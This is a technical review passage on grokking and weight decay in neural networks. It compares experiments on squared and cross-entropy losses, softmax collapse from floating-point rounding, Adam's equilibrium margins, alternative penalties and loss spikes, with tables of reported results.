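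In Tian's experiments on addition modulo 71, networks with 2,048 hidden units grokked with λ = 0.0002 but not with λ = 0. In both cases the output weights changed first and the hidden weights later, as the theory implies.

In Tian's theory, weight decay strengthens the gradient itself, whereas in the account of Lyle and colleagues it raises the effective learning rate by shrinking the weights, so a given update changes them proportionally more. The exact proportionality to λ in Tian's theory holds for plain gradient descent, but Adam's rescaling would cancel much of a constant factor in the gradient.

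Tian concludes that weight decay is sufficient for feature learning but not necessary, because a large initial learning rate could also give the hidden layer enough signal before the output layer fits the data. He similarly explains that StableMax succeeds because it slows the fit to the training labels, so the hidden layer receives a useful gradient for longer.

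## Results with no weight decay, more of it, or a different penalty

Some networks grok without weight decay, and some grok while their weight norm rises, so neither decay nor a falling norm is necessary for grokking. But many networks fail to grok at λ = 0, and the experiments differ in loss function, training data and training length.

The clearest cases of grokking without weight decay use squared loss. In *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), networks with one hidden layer grokked consistently on many modular functions under plain full-batch gradient descent with no regularization, given enough epochs and a large enough share of the operation table as training data. Regularization and adaptive optimizers made grokking happen sooner and with less data. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result for a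 shallow network on polynomial regression.

Transformers trained on cross-entropy usually fail to grok without weight decay. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, Xu (2026) trained two-layer transformers on addition and multiplication modulo 97 at the same time. They grokked at every decay strength λ from 0.1 to 1, but none grokked at λ = 0 in runs of 50,000 to 250,000 steps. Transformers trained on only one operation also failed to grok without decay.

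| Work | Task | Training data | Loss and precision | Optimizer | Result at λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Grokking modular arithmetic* | Many modular functions | Large enough share of the table | Squared | Gradient descent | Grokked |
| Kumar and colleagues | Polynomial regression | Medium-sized set | Squared | Gradient descent | Grokked |
| *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* | Labels that depend on one weak feature | More examples than noise features | Squared | Gradient flow | Proved to grok |
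| *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* | Addition modulo 10 | 80% | Cross-entropy, float32 | AdamW | Grokked in 20% of runs |
| Prieto and colleagues | Addition modulo 113 | 40% | Cross-entropy, float32 and float64 | Adam | Stayed at chance |
| Singh and colleagues | Addition and subtraction modulo 107 | 30% | StableMax, precision not stated | Adam | Failed in 15,000 iterations |
| Singh and colleagues, with distillation | The same | 20% and 30% | StableMax plus imitation, precision not stated | Adam | Generalized quickly |
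| Xu | Addition and multiplication modulo 97 | 50% | Cross-entropy, precision not stated | AdamW | Failed in 50,000 to 250,000 steps |

The loss function explains much of this pattern, since squared loss rules out both softmax collapse and runaway outputs.

Xu's longest runs were a quarter as long as the million-step run of Power and colleagues, which also used half of a modulo 97 table and no weight decay, and which did eventually grok. Xu's runs therefore don't show that the networks would never have generalized. Xu studied the geometry of training rather than margins or rounding, so softmax collapse remains a possible cause of their failure to generalize. Runs with the repaired cross-entropy test that possibility more directly.

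Singh and colleagues' runs without distillation are some evidence against the numerical-stability account. Even with StableMax, their transformers failed to generalize within 15,000 iterations at λ = 0, while those with λ = 1 grokked. Stable gradients were not enough to produce generalization in that time. The transformers trained by distillation did generalize at λ = 0, but without the usual long delay, so they are weak evidence about grokking.

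Success at λ = 0 can also depend on the size of the model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) compares the model size at which grokking begins with a predicted size for six moduli and seven strengths of weight decay. The experiments yielded both sizes for all six moduli at λ = 0.3, but for only two at λ = 0 and none at λ = 3.

### How squared loss can produce grokking without decay

Kumar and colleagues explain late generalization as a move from lazy to rich training. In lazy training, the network fits the data by recombining features that hardly change from their random starting values, while in rich training it learns new features. They argue that grokking occurs under three conditions, none of which involves weight decay. The network must start out lazy, its initial features must suit the task poorly, and the training set must be large enough for the network to generalize eventually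 but not so large that test loss falls together with training loss.

Under squared loss without weight decay, learning stops once the training loss reaches zero. The network therefore has to find the general rule before then, after it gets every training answer right but while some loss remains.

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* contains a proof of grokking at λ = 0 in a small model that works this way. Each label is +1 or −1. One input feature equals the label times a small number ε, so it predicts the label perfectly but gives a weak signal. The other d features are random noise. The model's output is

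f = u · v · (useful feature) + w · (noise features)

where u and v are single weights and w is a list of d weights. The model quickly adjusts w to fit most of the labels in its n training examples. The contribution of the useful feature, θ = εuv, grows much more slowly because ε is small. If d is less than n, the noise features can't fit all the labels exactly. The remaining error keeps pushing θ towards 1, and the noise weights fade as it grows. The delay is roughly proportional to 1/(2ε(1 − d/n)).

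One of the experiments used ε = 0.01, 400 examples and 360 noise features. If θ starts at 0.01, the theory predicts that the model reaches 95% test accuracy after about 3,100 units of time with no weight decay and about 3,900 with λ = 0.0001. The model never reaches 95% if λ is above about 0.00017. Weight decay slows grokking here, the opposite of what the norm-minimization account predicts.

Weight decay is harmful here because the generalizing solution needs larger weights. The weight norm is only about 3 when the model relies on noise. To bring θ to 1, u and v must each grow to 10, which raises the norm to about 14.

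The small model is only partly comparable to a network trained on an arithmetic table. When the noise features outnumber the examples, the small model can fit every label from noise alone, and its test accuracy ends at chance. A large network trained on part of an arithmetic table also has enough weights to memorize every training answer. But the small model is given the useful feature as an input, while a network learning modular addition has to learn its own.

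### What a rising norm says about efficiency

Singh and colleagues argue that their rising norms count against the circuit-efficiency account. Truong and colleagues describe a similar argument by Golechha, who reported grokking on handwritten digits and film reviews without weight decay and with a growing norm, and concluded that the norm correlates with grokking but doesn't cause it. These results, like Lyle and colleagues' runs at a fixed norm, refute the idea that the norm must fall. But efficiency depends on how much norm a circuit needs to produce a logit of a given size, which the total norm doesn't measure.

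In the earlier two-circuit example, the memorizing circuit needs 40 units of squared norm per unit of logit gap, and the generalizing circuit needs 10. Suppose a network first memorizes with a gap of 10, which takes a norm of 20. It then switches entirely to the generalizing circuit, and without decay the cross-entropy pushes the gap up to 60. The norm rises to about 24.5, even though the new circuit is four times as efficient.

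A fair test of efficiency would compare the logits per unit of norm before and after grokking, or the normalized margin if the network is homogeneous. Singh and colleagues measured only the total norm. In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, test accuracy depends only on the ratio θ/‖w‖, which doesn't change if the useful and noise parts of the output grow by the same factor. This ratio is closer to a measure of efficiency, but it compares the useful part with the noise part, not the logits with the norm they require.

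That model is still an exception to the idea that grokking leads to a more efficient solution. Training ends at the generalizing solution there because the memorizing one can't fit the training data exactly. When both can fit the data, something else must explain why training reaches one rather than the other.

For modular addition, the normalized margin could be that reason. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates a theorem by Morwani and colleagues about two-layer networks with a squaring activation. The theorem applies to addition modulo P when the network has at least 4(P − 1) hidden units, or 448 for P = 113. If such a network has the largest possible margin for weights of a given size, each hidden unit computes one of the single-frequency waves that make up the rotation algorithm, and together the units use every frequency. But the theorem concerns the margin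 over the whole addition table, so it doesn't show that the same solution has the largest margin on a partial training set.

### How the delay changes with the strength of decay

If weight decay only prevented rounding errors, it would only need to be strong enough to keep the margins below the precision threshold. In the two-circuit example, an L2 penalty of about 10⁻⁸ is enough for float32, and a stronger one should help little. If decay instead makes the weights drift towards a better solution, the delay should be roughly inversely proportional to the decay strength λ.

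Three sweeps allow this check. Manir and Rupa trained a simple network with momentum on 20% of the addition table modulo 97. Xu used AdamW on half of the addition table. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports ten runs at each weight decay strength, also modulo 97. The results table counts steps from the start of training for Xu and from memorization for the other two.

| Experiment | λ | Steps to generalization | λ × steps |
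|---|---|---|---|
| Manir and Rupa, simple network | 0.0001 | 220,000 | 22 |
| | 0.0005 | 45,333 | 23 |
| | 0.001 | 25,333 | 25 |
| Xu, addition | 0.1 | 97,967 | 9,800 |
| | 0.2 | 45,167 | 9,000 |
| | 0.3 | 28,467 | 8,500 |
| | 0.5 | 16,267 | 8,100 |
| | 1.0 | 13,333 | 13,300 |
| *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* | 0.1 | about 12,100 | 1,210 |
| | 0.3 | about 4,200 | 1,260 |
| | 0.5 | about 2,150 | 1,070 |
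| | 1.0 | about 990 | 990 |

Within each sweep, the last column changes little compared with the delays, except at Xu's strongest setting. Manir and Rupa's results are hard to explain by rounding. Their weakest reliable decay, 0.0001, is already about 10,000 times the penalty that prevents rounding errors in the two-circuit example, yet increasing it tenfold cut the delay by almost 90%. Under the 1/λ rule, their runs at λ = 0.00001 would have needed more than two million steps, but they stopped at 400,000, which may be why they failed.

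Saturation could also produce the same 1/λ rule. With plain gradient descent and an L2 penalty, the weights stop growing when L · g · e⁻ᵐ equals λ‖θ‖², the balance described earlier. If the norm and the logit gap g change little, halving λ halves e⁻ᵐ. That also halves the gradient available for learning anything new, so training would take about twice as long. A delay near 1/λ therefore counts against rounding as the main cause, but it doesn't distinguish drift from saturation.

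AdamW rescales small gradients, which should weaken the saturation effect, yet Xu's delays still follow the rule up to λ = 0.5. This result favours drift, but AdamW sweeps are weaker evidence against rounding. When the gradients fall far below Adam's constant ε, decay of strength λ acts like an L2 penalty of strength ελ. With ε = 10⁻⁸, the generalizing circuit in the two-circuit example has a margin of about 16.8 at λ = 1 and 19.1 at λ = 0.1, both above the float32 threshold of 16.6. Changing λ under AdamW could therefore change how much rounding error occurs.

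The learning-speed account allows grokking time to depend on λ in more than one way. Once growth and decay balance, each step turns the weights by an angle of √(2ηλ). If successive steps point the same way, the time needed to turn a given angle is proportional to 1/√λ. If they point in random directions, it is proportional to 1/λ. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026) found that the time to grok fell as λ to the power −0.757, so doubling the decay cut it by about 41%. This exponent lies between the two predictions, but it could also come from adding a 1/λ delay to the time spent memorizing, which decay doesn't shorten.

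### When decay is too weak or too strong

Verma also estimated a boundary at λ ≈ 0.016, below which almost no transformers grokked. Such a boundary may partly reflect how long the experimenters trained. In Pracher and colleagues' derivation for squared loss, a network stays in the memorizing regime if its task-relevant features don't become strong enough within the available number of updates, so more updates would move the boundary to a lower λ. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, none of the ten runs at λ = 0.01 grokked, but by the 1/λ rule the delay at that value would be about 120,000 steps.

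The upper limit has a different cause. In the following cases, weight decay destroyed what the network needed to learn, so protecting the gradient was no longer enough. In Manir and Rupa's simple network, λ = 0.002 prevented memorization within 60,000 steps, although λ = 0.001 gave the fastest grokking. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, three of ten runs grokked at λ = 2, after an average of almost 44,000 steps, and none did at λ = 5. Verma's transformers collapsed at λ = 10, with identical patterns in all their attention heads.

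The limits also depend on the network. Manir and Rupa's transformer failed at λ = 0.01 but did best at λ = 5, the strongest decay they tried. In between, its average delay fell from about 203,000 steps at λ = 0.1 to 35,000 at λ = 0.5, then rose to 65,000 at λ = 2. The rise may be chance, since each setting had three runs and their results varied widely.

The 12,000-parameter transformer in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* grokked in 20% of runs with no weight decay (λ = 0), 27% at λ = 0.01, 90% at λ = 0.1 and 0% at λ = 1. It trained on 80 pairs in batches of 16, for at most about 7,500 steps, with a learning rate of 0.003. Over a full run, decay alone would shrink a weight by about 20% at λ = 0.01 and about 90% at λ = 0.1. The weaker decay therefore had little time to shrink the weights, and given the small number of runs, its 27% is not clearly different from the 20% without decay.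 At λ = 1, the best test accuracy averaged 2%, below the 10% expected from guessing.

These runs are a limited test of delayed generalization. The test set had only 20 pairs, any run that reached 70% accuracy on it counted as grokked, and in successful runs test accuracy was never far behind training accuracy.

The same transformer is sensitive to ordinary rounding. Changing the number of processor threads affects only the order in which the computer adds numbers, but it reversed the outcome in 49 of 300 paired runs at λ = 0.01. The reversals went in both directions, so the total number of runs that grokked barely changed, from 74 to 81. Softmax collapse, by contrast, pushes every affected run towards failure. Because rounding alone can change the outcome, a single run at λ = 0 is weak evidence about whether weight decay is necessary.

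### Penalties that favour sparse or low-rank weights

If weight decay selects a solution, other penalties that favour a property of the right answer should be able to do so too. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) tested two such penalties in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*. The ℓ1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights, which favours sparse solutions with many weights at zero. The nuclear-norm penalty adds up the singular values of each weight matrix, which favours matrices built from a few patterns.

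They proved that, under certain conditions on the loss near the starting point, gradient descent with a small penalty of strength β and a learning rate α has two stages. The model first fits the data while its parameters are still close to where they began. It then moves near the solution favoured by the penalty, which takes a number of further steps proportional to 1/(αβ). The model groks if that solution generalizes.

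A case with two unknowns shows how this can happen while the ordinary weight norm rises. Suppose the training data require x₁ + 2x₂ = 2 and the true answer is (0, 1). Gradient descent from zero reaches (0.4, 0.8), which has the smallest norm of any solution that fits the data, about 0.89. An ℓ1 penalty is lower at (0, 1), where the absolute values add up to 1 instead of 1.2. As the penalty moves the solution there, the norm rises from 0.89 to 1. Ordinary weight decay would not move the solution from (0.4, 0.8) to (0, 1), because it penalizes the larger norm.

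The same thing happened at a larger scale when Notsawo and colleagues tried to recover 100 unknown numbers, only five of them nonzero, from 30 measurements. With β = 0.00001, the model fitted the measurements early and found the right numbers much later. In a similar experiment, they used a nuclear-norm penalty to fill in a 10 × 10 matrix of rank 2 from 70 measurements. After the model fitted the measurements, the unneeded singular values shrank to zero one after another, starting with the smallest.

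Notsawo and colleagues proved that on these problems, an L2 penalty generally leaves an error that more training can't remove when there are fewer measurements than unknowns. When they started with large weights, weight decay produced a sudden late drop in test error, but the model still had the wrong answer. This is strong evidence that a penalty can matter because of the solution it selects, since these problems have no softmax and weight decay kept the weights small without finding the right values.

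The results on modular addition are less decisive. A network with one hidden layer, trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 97, grokked under either penalty, and weaker penalties or lower learning rates lengthened the delay. The ordinary norm rose under the ℓ1 penalty. But both penalties also restrain the logits, so they could have helped by preventing saturation or softmax collapse. Nanda and colleagues did not get grokking with an ℓ1 penalty, and the ℓ1 result here shows that Prieto and colleagues' explanation of that failure can't apply to every network.

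Ordinary weight decay can favour sparsity in a network with several layers. If two weights u and v contribute only through their product, the smallest possible value of (u² + v²)/2 for a given product is |uv|, so an L2 penalty on the two weights acts like an ℓ1 penalty on the product. Notsawo and colleagues found that deeper linear networks recovered sparse and low-rank solutions without a penalty, because gradient descent already favours such solutions in those networks.

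*Why Do You Grok?* (2024) studies a third penalty, on the largest absolute value of any weight, in a two-layer network learning modular addition. Xie and Li proved that AdamW keeps the absolute value of every weight within 1/λ, so this penalty is arguably a closer match to AdamW than an L2 penalty is.

### Changing weight decay during training

*The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) reports an experiment that removed weight decay after a network had grokked a task about nested brackets. Accuracy fell by only 0.009, and the share of variance in nesting depth explained by a linear readout rose from 0.85 to 0.99. The paper concludes that weight decay drives the later compression of the network and not generalization. The claim about compression is reasonable, but the claim about generalization doesn't follow, because the experiment began after the network had generalized. It shows that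 this network didn't need weight decay to keep its solution, which is consistent with every account of weight decay's role.

Changes made before generalization are more informative. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, raised or lowered weight decay for 500 epochs and then restored it, at many points between memorization and generalization. They compared each altered run with one that continued unchanged from the same saved state. Their main task was to say whether two numbers from 0 to 47 have the same parity. They repeated the experiment on sparse parity and on addition modulo 67, for a total of 239,260 altered runs. They never switched weight decay off, and on the main task they changed it by at most 0.25 from its normal value of 5.

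Changing the weight decay early in training had irregular effects, and a small increase could either speed up or delay generalization. Later in training, larger increases made the network generalize sooner, and larger decreases delayed it more. In one run, this pattern appeared around epoch 5,000 to 5,500, when test accuracy was still at chance. Test accuracy first reached 95% at about epoch 9,600.

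The timing of a change also affected which solution the network reached. Lin and Wang took the weights of the altered and unaltered networks when each first reached 95% test accuracy, and measured the test loss along a straight line between them. The loss often rose sharply along this line if the change came early, but hardly rose if it came late. Late changes therefore seemed to affect how soon the network reached a solution more than which solution it reached.

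These results are hard to explain if decay only turns protection against rounding on or off. A decay of 5 should protect the network about as well as 5.25 does, yet this small difference changed when the network generalized. Saturation is still possible, because even a small change in decay alters the gradients a little.

Lin and Wang interpret the orderly stage as a slow drift among solutions that fit the data, as in the theory of Boursier and colleagues. But on the main task the weight norm stayed within about 4% of its value at memorization for most of the wait, which is surprising if the drift works by reducing the norm. Decay was still acting strongly on the weights. At Lin and Wang's learning rate of 0.001, a decay of 5 would shrink the weights by 92% in 500 epochs if the gradient updates didn't keep rebuilding them. The learning-speed account fits this constant shrinking and rebuilding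 well, since stronger decay makes each update rotate the weights further even when the norm hardly changes.

The norm may have stayed steady partly because of how Lin and Wang chose their runs. Only 105 of 1,000 initial runs on the main task had a long enough wait followed by a sharp enough rise, and they used the first 30 of these. They suggest that such a long wait requires growth and shrinkage to stay balanced. For addition modulo 67, they used every run. The norm in those runs clearly fell late in training, but the effects of changing the decay still became orderly before the network generalized.

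They also temporarily changed the strength of an ℓ1 penalty, using Notsawo and colleagues' network for addition modulo 97. A stronger penalty again made the network generalize sooner and a weaker one delayed it, but the size of the effect matched the size of the change only near the point of generalization.

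## What changes when the rounding error is removed

If weight decay helps networks grok mainly by preventing softmax collapse, it should make little difference once the computer calculates the loss correctly. Higher precision only postpones the error, but Barron and colleagues rewrote the calculation to remove the precision threshold.

### A cross-entropy that stays accurate

Standard code loses the small number e⁻ᵐ by adding it to 1. The repaired cross-entropy subtracts the correct answer's logit from each wrong answer's logit, then takes the log-sum-exp of these differences to get −m. Finally, it applies the softplus function, log(1 + eˣ), to −m. Numerical libraries can compute softplus accurately even when eˣ is tiny.

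The gradient on the correct logit is then minus the sum of the gradients on the wrong ones:

−e⁻ᵐ / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

The denominator may still round to 1, but the small number is kept in the numerator. In the earlier example with logits of 9, −9 and −9, the repaired code gives the right gradient instead of zero. It stays accurate in float32 up to a margin of about 88.

Maaz (2026), in *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, found the same rounding error in a different way, by generating thousands of random logits and checking whether the gradients summed to zero, as they should. The standard PyTorch softmax failed in float64 on the logits 0 and 37, just past the threshold of 36.7. Maaz also found that the repaired code, as first published, could return invalid gradients when the logits for the wrong classes were extremely low. Barron and colleagues have since corrected the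 code and report that the version used in their experiments never had this bug.

Unlike StableMax, the repaired loss leaves saturation unchanged, so if a network does better with it than with the standard loss, rounding error must be the reason.

### With weight decay, networks grok despite the error

Barron and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on half of the addition table modulo 31, about 480 pairs, for 10,000 epochs. They used AdamW with λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, and varied the loss, the precision and Adam's constant ε. They also tested zero-sum projection, a method from Liu and colleagues that subtracts the average logit gradient from each logit's gradient so that the gradients sum to zero again. The results in the table are averages over three to five runs.

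| Loss | Precision | Test accuracy, ε = 10⁻⁸ | Test accuracy, ε = 10⁻¹² | Test accuracy, ε = 10⁻¹⁶ | Final margin, ε = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired | float32 | 100.0% | 99.6% | 99.0% | 17.9 |
| Standard | float32 | 94.3% | 96.4% | 96.5% | 13.0 |
| Standard | bfloat16 | 93.3% | 94.9% | 94.2% | 5.1 |
| Standard | float64 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.2% | 17.9 |
| Zero-sum projection | float32 | 97.9% | 48.9% | 49.3% | 17.0 |
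| StableMax | float32 | 97.3% | 95.6% | 97.3% | 3,200 |
| StableMax | float64 | 97.4% | 96.7% | 95.6% | 3,170 |

At the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, the repaired loss reached 100.0% test accuracy in float32, compared with 94.3% for the standard loss and 97.3% for StableMax. Networks also grokked sooner with the repaired loss for all five random seeds. The standard loss in float64 matched the repaired loss in accuracy and margin, which confirms that rounding caused the difference. StableMax did no better in float64 than in float32, so its shortfall must have another cause.

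The benefit of the repair is modest here. The standard float32 results had a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points, and accuracy kept falling and recovering during training, so the final figure depends partly on when training stopped. Even in bfloat16, where collapse begins at a margin of only 5.5, test accuracy averaged 93.3%. With λ = 1, rounding made grokking slower and less complete but didn't prevent it.

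We can't determine from these runs how much weight decay contributed, because all of them used it. Barron and colleagues also trained networks on the same task without weight decay (λ = 0), using a variant of Adam called LaProp, but they report the margins from those runs and not the test accuracy.

### Where weight decay stops the margins

Even with a decay of λ = 1, the margins exceed the float32 threshold because of the constant ε in Adam's divisor.

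Suppose training has settled, so that a weight θ has a steady gradient g. Adam's running average of the gradient is then g, and its estimate of the gradient's size is |g|. The weight stops moving when Adam's step and the decay cancel:

|g| / (|g| + ε) = λ|θ|

The learning rate has dropped out because it multiplies both sides. As long as |g| is much larger than ε, the left side is close to 1, so Adam pushes at nearly full strength however small the gradient is. The push weakens only when |g| falls to around ε or below. If λ|θ| is much less than 1, the two sides balance at

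|g| ≈ ελ|θ|

After memorization, the gradient shrinks in proportion to e⁻ᵐ. Writing it as Ce⁻ᵐ gives

m ≈ log(1/ε) + log(C / (λ|θ|))

Barron and colleagues drop the second term and predict an equilibrium margin of about log(1/ε). This fits their measurements well:

| Adam's ε | Predicted margin | Measured margin, repaired loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 18.4 | 17.9 |
| 10⁻¹² | 27.6 | 27.4 |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 36.8 | 36.8 |

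At the usual ε, the equilibrium is above the float32 threshold of 16.6, so a network with the standard loss reaches softmax collapse just before weight decay would have stopped its margins from growing. At ε = 10⁻¹⁶, the equilibrium is slightly above the float64 threshold too, and the standard loss also begins to fail in float64.

Changing λ has little effect on the margin, which depends on λ only logarithmically. If the weights stayed the same size, λ would have to be almost four times larger to lower the margin from 17.9 to 16.6. Raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ is also enough, and Barron and colleagues report that the standard loss then settles without trouble.

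This counts against part of the numerical-stability account. Prieto and colleagues say that one of the main roles of weight decay is to prevent floating-point errors, but at common settings it doesn't reliably prevent them, and the networks grok anyway. Weight decay could still help networks recover from collapse, but networks trained with the repaired loss don't collapse.

The other part of their account, about naive loss minimization, still holds after the rounding error is removed. Weight decay still stops the logits from growing, but at a higher margin than the float32 threshold. In the LaProp runs without weight decay (λ = 0), nothing balanced the gradient, and the margins rose past log(1/ε) and kept drifting upwards.

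The same balance explains the large margins under StableMax. If the correct logit is z and the 30 wrong ones are all −z, the gradient on the correct logit is about 30/z³. This falls to 10⁻⁸ only when z is about 1,400, which corresponds to a margin of about 2,900, close to the measured 3,200. StableMax avoids rounding errors by keeping gradients large, but this also lets the logits grow much further before weight decay stops them.

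### Without weight decay, the repair matters more

For runs without weight decay, Barron and colleagues trained two-layer MLPs on two other tasks, a² + b² and a³ + b modulo 97, with λ = 0 and ε = 10⁻¹⁶. On a² + b², the standard and repaired losses performed almost identically until test accuracy reached 61%. At around step 1,250, the margins under the standard loss reached the float32 threshold, the loss spiked, and test accuracy fell to 23%. With the repaired loss, test accuracy kept rising, to 85%. On a³ + b, test accuracy under the standard loss fell similarly, from 60% to 21%.

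This is strong evidence that rounding can ruin a run that would otherwise keep improving. But test accuracy had reached 61% before the error appeared. These runs don't test the harder case for the numerical-stability account, in which a network is still at chance accuracy when collapse begins.

With λ = 0.2 and ε = 10⁻¹², networks using the repaired loss reached 100% on both tasks. The gap between 85% and 100% may not be a benefit of weight decay that remains once the arithmetic is correct, because the tasks don't seem to limit accuracy to 85%. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024), which trained similar networks with squared loss, hypothesizes that a two-layer network can reach 100% test accuracy whenever the answer depends only on a sum of one function of a and one function of b. Both tasks have this form. *Grokking modular arithmetic* reports that, under squared loss, various optimizers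 approximately found the right weights for such functions, with and without regularization.

The two sets of runs also differ in ε, but this probably doesn't explain the gap. A smaller ε lets Adam keep taking full-sized steps at larger margins, which should have helped the network without decay keep learning. On addition modulo 31, networks trained with the repaired loss did only 0.6 points worse when ε was lowered from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁶, although those networks had weight decay.

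A bigger problem is that Barron and colleagues don't state in the text how long either set of networks trained, so the network at 85% may just have needed more time. In that case, weight decay would have sped up generalization without being necessary for it.

An accuracy of 85% is also hard to interpret on this task, because a and 97 − a have the same square. Most pairs therefore have the same answer as three others, formed by replacing one or both numbers a with 97 − a. If half of all pairs were in the training set, as in the examples in *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, about seven in eight test pairs would have at least one of those three in the training set. A network could then get close to 87% by learning which numbers are interchangeable and remembering the answers, without learning to add the squares. Only the last 15 points may require the general rule.

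If the gap is real, vanishing steps are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because at ε = 10⁻¹⁶ Adam compensates for the shrinking gradient up to a margin of about 37. The remaining benefit of weight decay could come from favouring a better solution, or from keeping the weights small enough for each step to change them substantially.

The closest evidence on the harder case is still the comparison by Prieto and colleagues on 40% of the table modulo 113. Without weight decay, StableMax produced grokking but a float64 softmax did not. The float64 loss behaves much like the repaired loss until the margin reaches 36.7, so the repair alone might not have been enough there either. But the float64 network eventually collapsed, so the comparison doesn't completely rule out rounding as the reason it failed to grok.

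Nanda and colleagues' network also failed to grok without weight decay (λ = 0) when trained on 30% of the same table. According to Barron and colleagues, Nanda's and Varma's groups both converted to float64 to reduce these numerical problems. If Nanda's group did so in the run without weight decay, float32 rounding in the loss can't explain the failure. Varma's group's conversion would also make rounding less likely to have influenced their circuit-efficiency experiments.

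Reducing rounding error doesn't always restrain the logits either. Liu and colleagues trained a 110-million-parameter language model without weight decay for 100,000 steps. About 3% of the tokens in each step had a loss of exactly zero. When they computed the loss in float64 instead of float32, the average logit ended at 498 instead of 183. They attribute the growth to uneven word frequencies, which push the output weights in a common direction, and suggest that rounding had partly held it back.

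### Why loss spikes can accompany better test accuracy

The spike that ruined the run on a² + b² was a slingshot. Slingshots occur when gradients lost to softmax collapse suddenly return and Adam, whose step size is still scaled to much smaller gradients, takes too large a step. In one calculation by Liu and colleagues, the gradient jumps from about 3 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. The loss then rises back to about the level of random guessing.

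Computing only the loss in float64, with the weights still in float32, removed the spikes. Raising Adam's ε to 10⁻⁵ also removed them, because it limits how much Adam can enlarge a small gradient. In a narrow network, however, float64 removed the late spikes but not the oscillations early in training, which come from steps that are too large for the curvature of the loss. A forum post on sparse parity, *the slingshot helps with learning*, describes slingshots under hinge loss, which doesn't use a softmax. So a spike alone doesn't show that softmax collapse has occurred.

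Liu and colleagues found that when a network learned division modulo 97 without weight decay, its test accuracy rose in steps, one at each spike, until it reached 100%. They suggest that each spike moves the network's weights away from a point where learning had stalled to a better one, where training can resume.

The zero-sum projection results suggest that the spikes partly remedy a problem that rounding creates. Projection removes the spikes but doesn't restore the correct answer's full gradient. After collapse on addition modulo 31, the correct answer receives only 1/31 of the gradient it should. At ε = 10⁻¹² the projected runs ended at 48.9% test accuracy, about what a network would get by memorizing half the table and treating a + b and b + a alike. The standard loss, which has both the rounding error and the spikes, averaged 96.4%, and the repaired loss, which has neither, averaged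 99.6%.

These projected runs also show that weight decay isn't sufficient for grokking when the gradients are badly wrong. They used λ = 1, just like the runs that succeeded.

Barron and colleagues offer another explanation for networks with layer normalization before the output and no weight decay. A spike enlarges the weights, which lowers the effective learning rate, while the normalization cancels the effect on the logits. This resembles the fixed-norm experiment of Lyle and colleagues, in which raising the learning rate and then lowering it led to generalization.

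Layer normalization can't explain every helpful spike, since Liu and colleagues left it out of their main modular-arithmetic runs. It is also unclear why spikes helped their networks but badly damaged the one trained on a² + b², which had neither layer normalization nor weight decay. The networks, tasks and values of ε all differed.

Removing the spikes with float64 has had different effects on test accuracy in different experiments:

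| Experiment | Weight decay | Effect of float64 on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Barron and colleagues, addition modulo 31, ε = 10⁻⁸ | λ = 1 | Rose from 94.3% to 100.0% |
| Prieto and colleagues, 60% or 70% of the table modulo 113 | None | Rose further before collapse |
| Prieto and colleagues, 40% of the table modulo 113 | None | Stayed at chance |
| van den Beemt and colleagues, 1,000 images of digits | None | Lost the small gain that came with the spikes |

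Liu and colleagues don't report test accuracy for their float64 runs. Their division experiment therefore doesn't show whether the same network would have generalized without spikes and, if so, whether generalization would have taken longer.

### A late improvement that was not grokking

Van den Beemt and colleagues warn about interpreting changes late in training. They re-examined a 2024 claim by Humayun and colleagues that networks trained long past memorization become resistant to adversarial attacks, which alter an input slightly to make the network misclassify it. Humayun and colleagues called this a form of grokking.

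Van den Beemt and colleagues used an attack that finds harmful changes to an image by following the gradient of the loss. After softmax collapse, that gradient is missing or misleading, so the attack fails even if the network is as vulnerable as before. The late rise in resistance disappeared in float64 for a small network trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Higher precision only postponed the rise for a larger image classifier, because its logits outgrew even float64. When they rescaled the logits before calculating the attack's gradient, the larger classifier had almost no resistance.

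Part of the change in the small network was real. Networks that had gone through loss spikes kept some resistance even to stronger attacks, perhaps because the spikes slightly regularized them.

The late rise also appeared with squared loss, where softmax collapse is impossible. Adam caused it by enlarging tiny gradients until training became unstable and many hidden units stopped responding to any training example. In the small network, raising Adam's ε constant to 10⁻⁴ removed both the instability and the apparent gain in resistance. Squared loss therefore prevents the misleading late changes that come from softmax collapse, but experiments that use it with Adam still need a check for those caused by the optimizer.

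## Whether the weight norm or the size of the logits sets the delay

A high weight norm is associated with late generalization even without the rounding error. Large weights might delay generalization directly, because each update changes them proportionally less. They might instead delay it only by producing large logits. Truong and colleagues measured how strongly the norm affects the delay, and in a follow-up Truong tried to separate the norm's effect from that of the logits.

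### Training at a fixed norm

Truong and colleagues trained a small MLP on 40% of the pairs for addition modulo 59 (about 1,390), using AdamW with λ = 1. Its weight norm rose during memorization and then fell, and the network grokked when the norm reached about 54.5, which we call its natural norm. In other runs they used a norm clamp, which rescales all the weight matrices by a common factor after every step to keep the norm at a chosen value. They did the same with a one-layer transformer without layer normalization, whose natural norm was about 37. The table gives the median number of steps to 90% test accuracy over 16 seeds.

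| Held norm ÷ natural norm | MLP | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 718 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 6,608 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 73,966 |
| 1.20 | – | 99,920 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | – |

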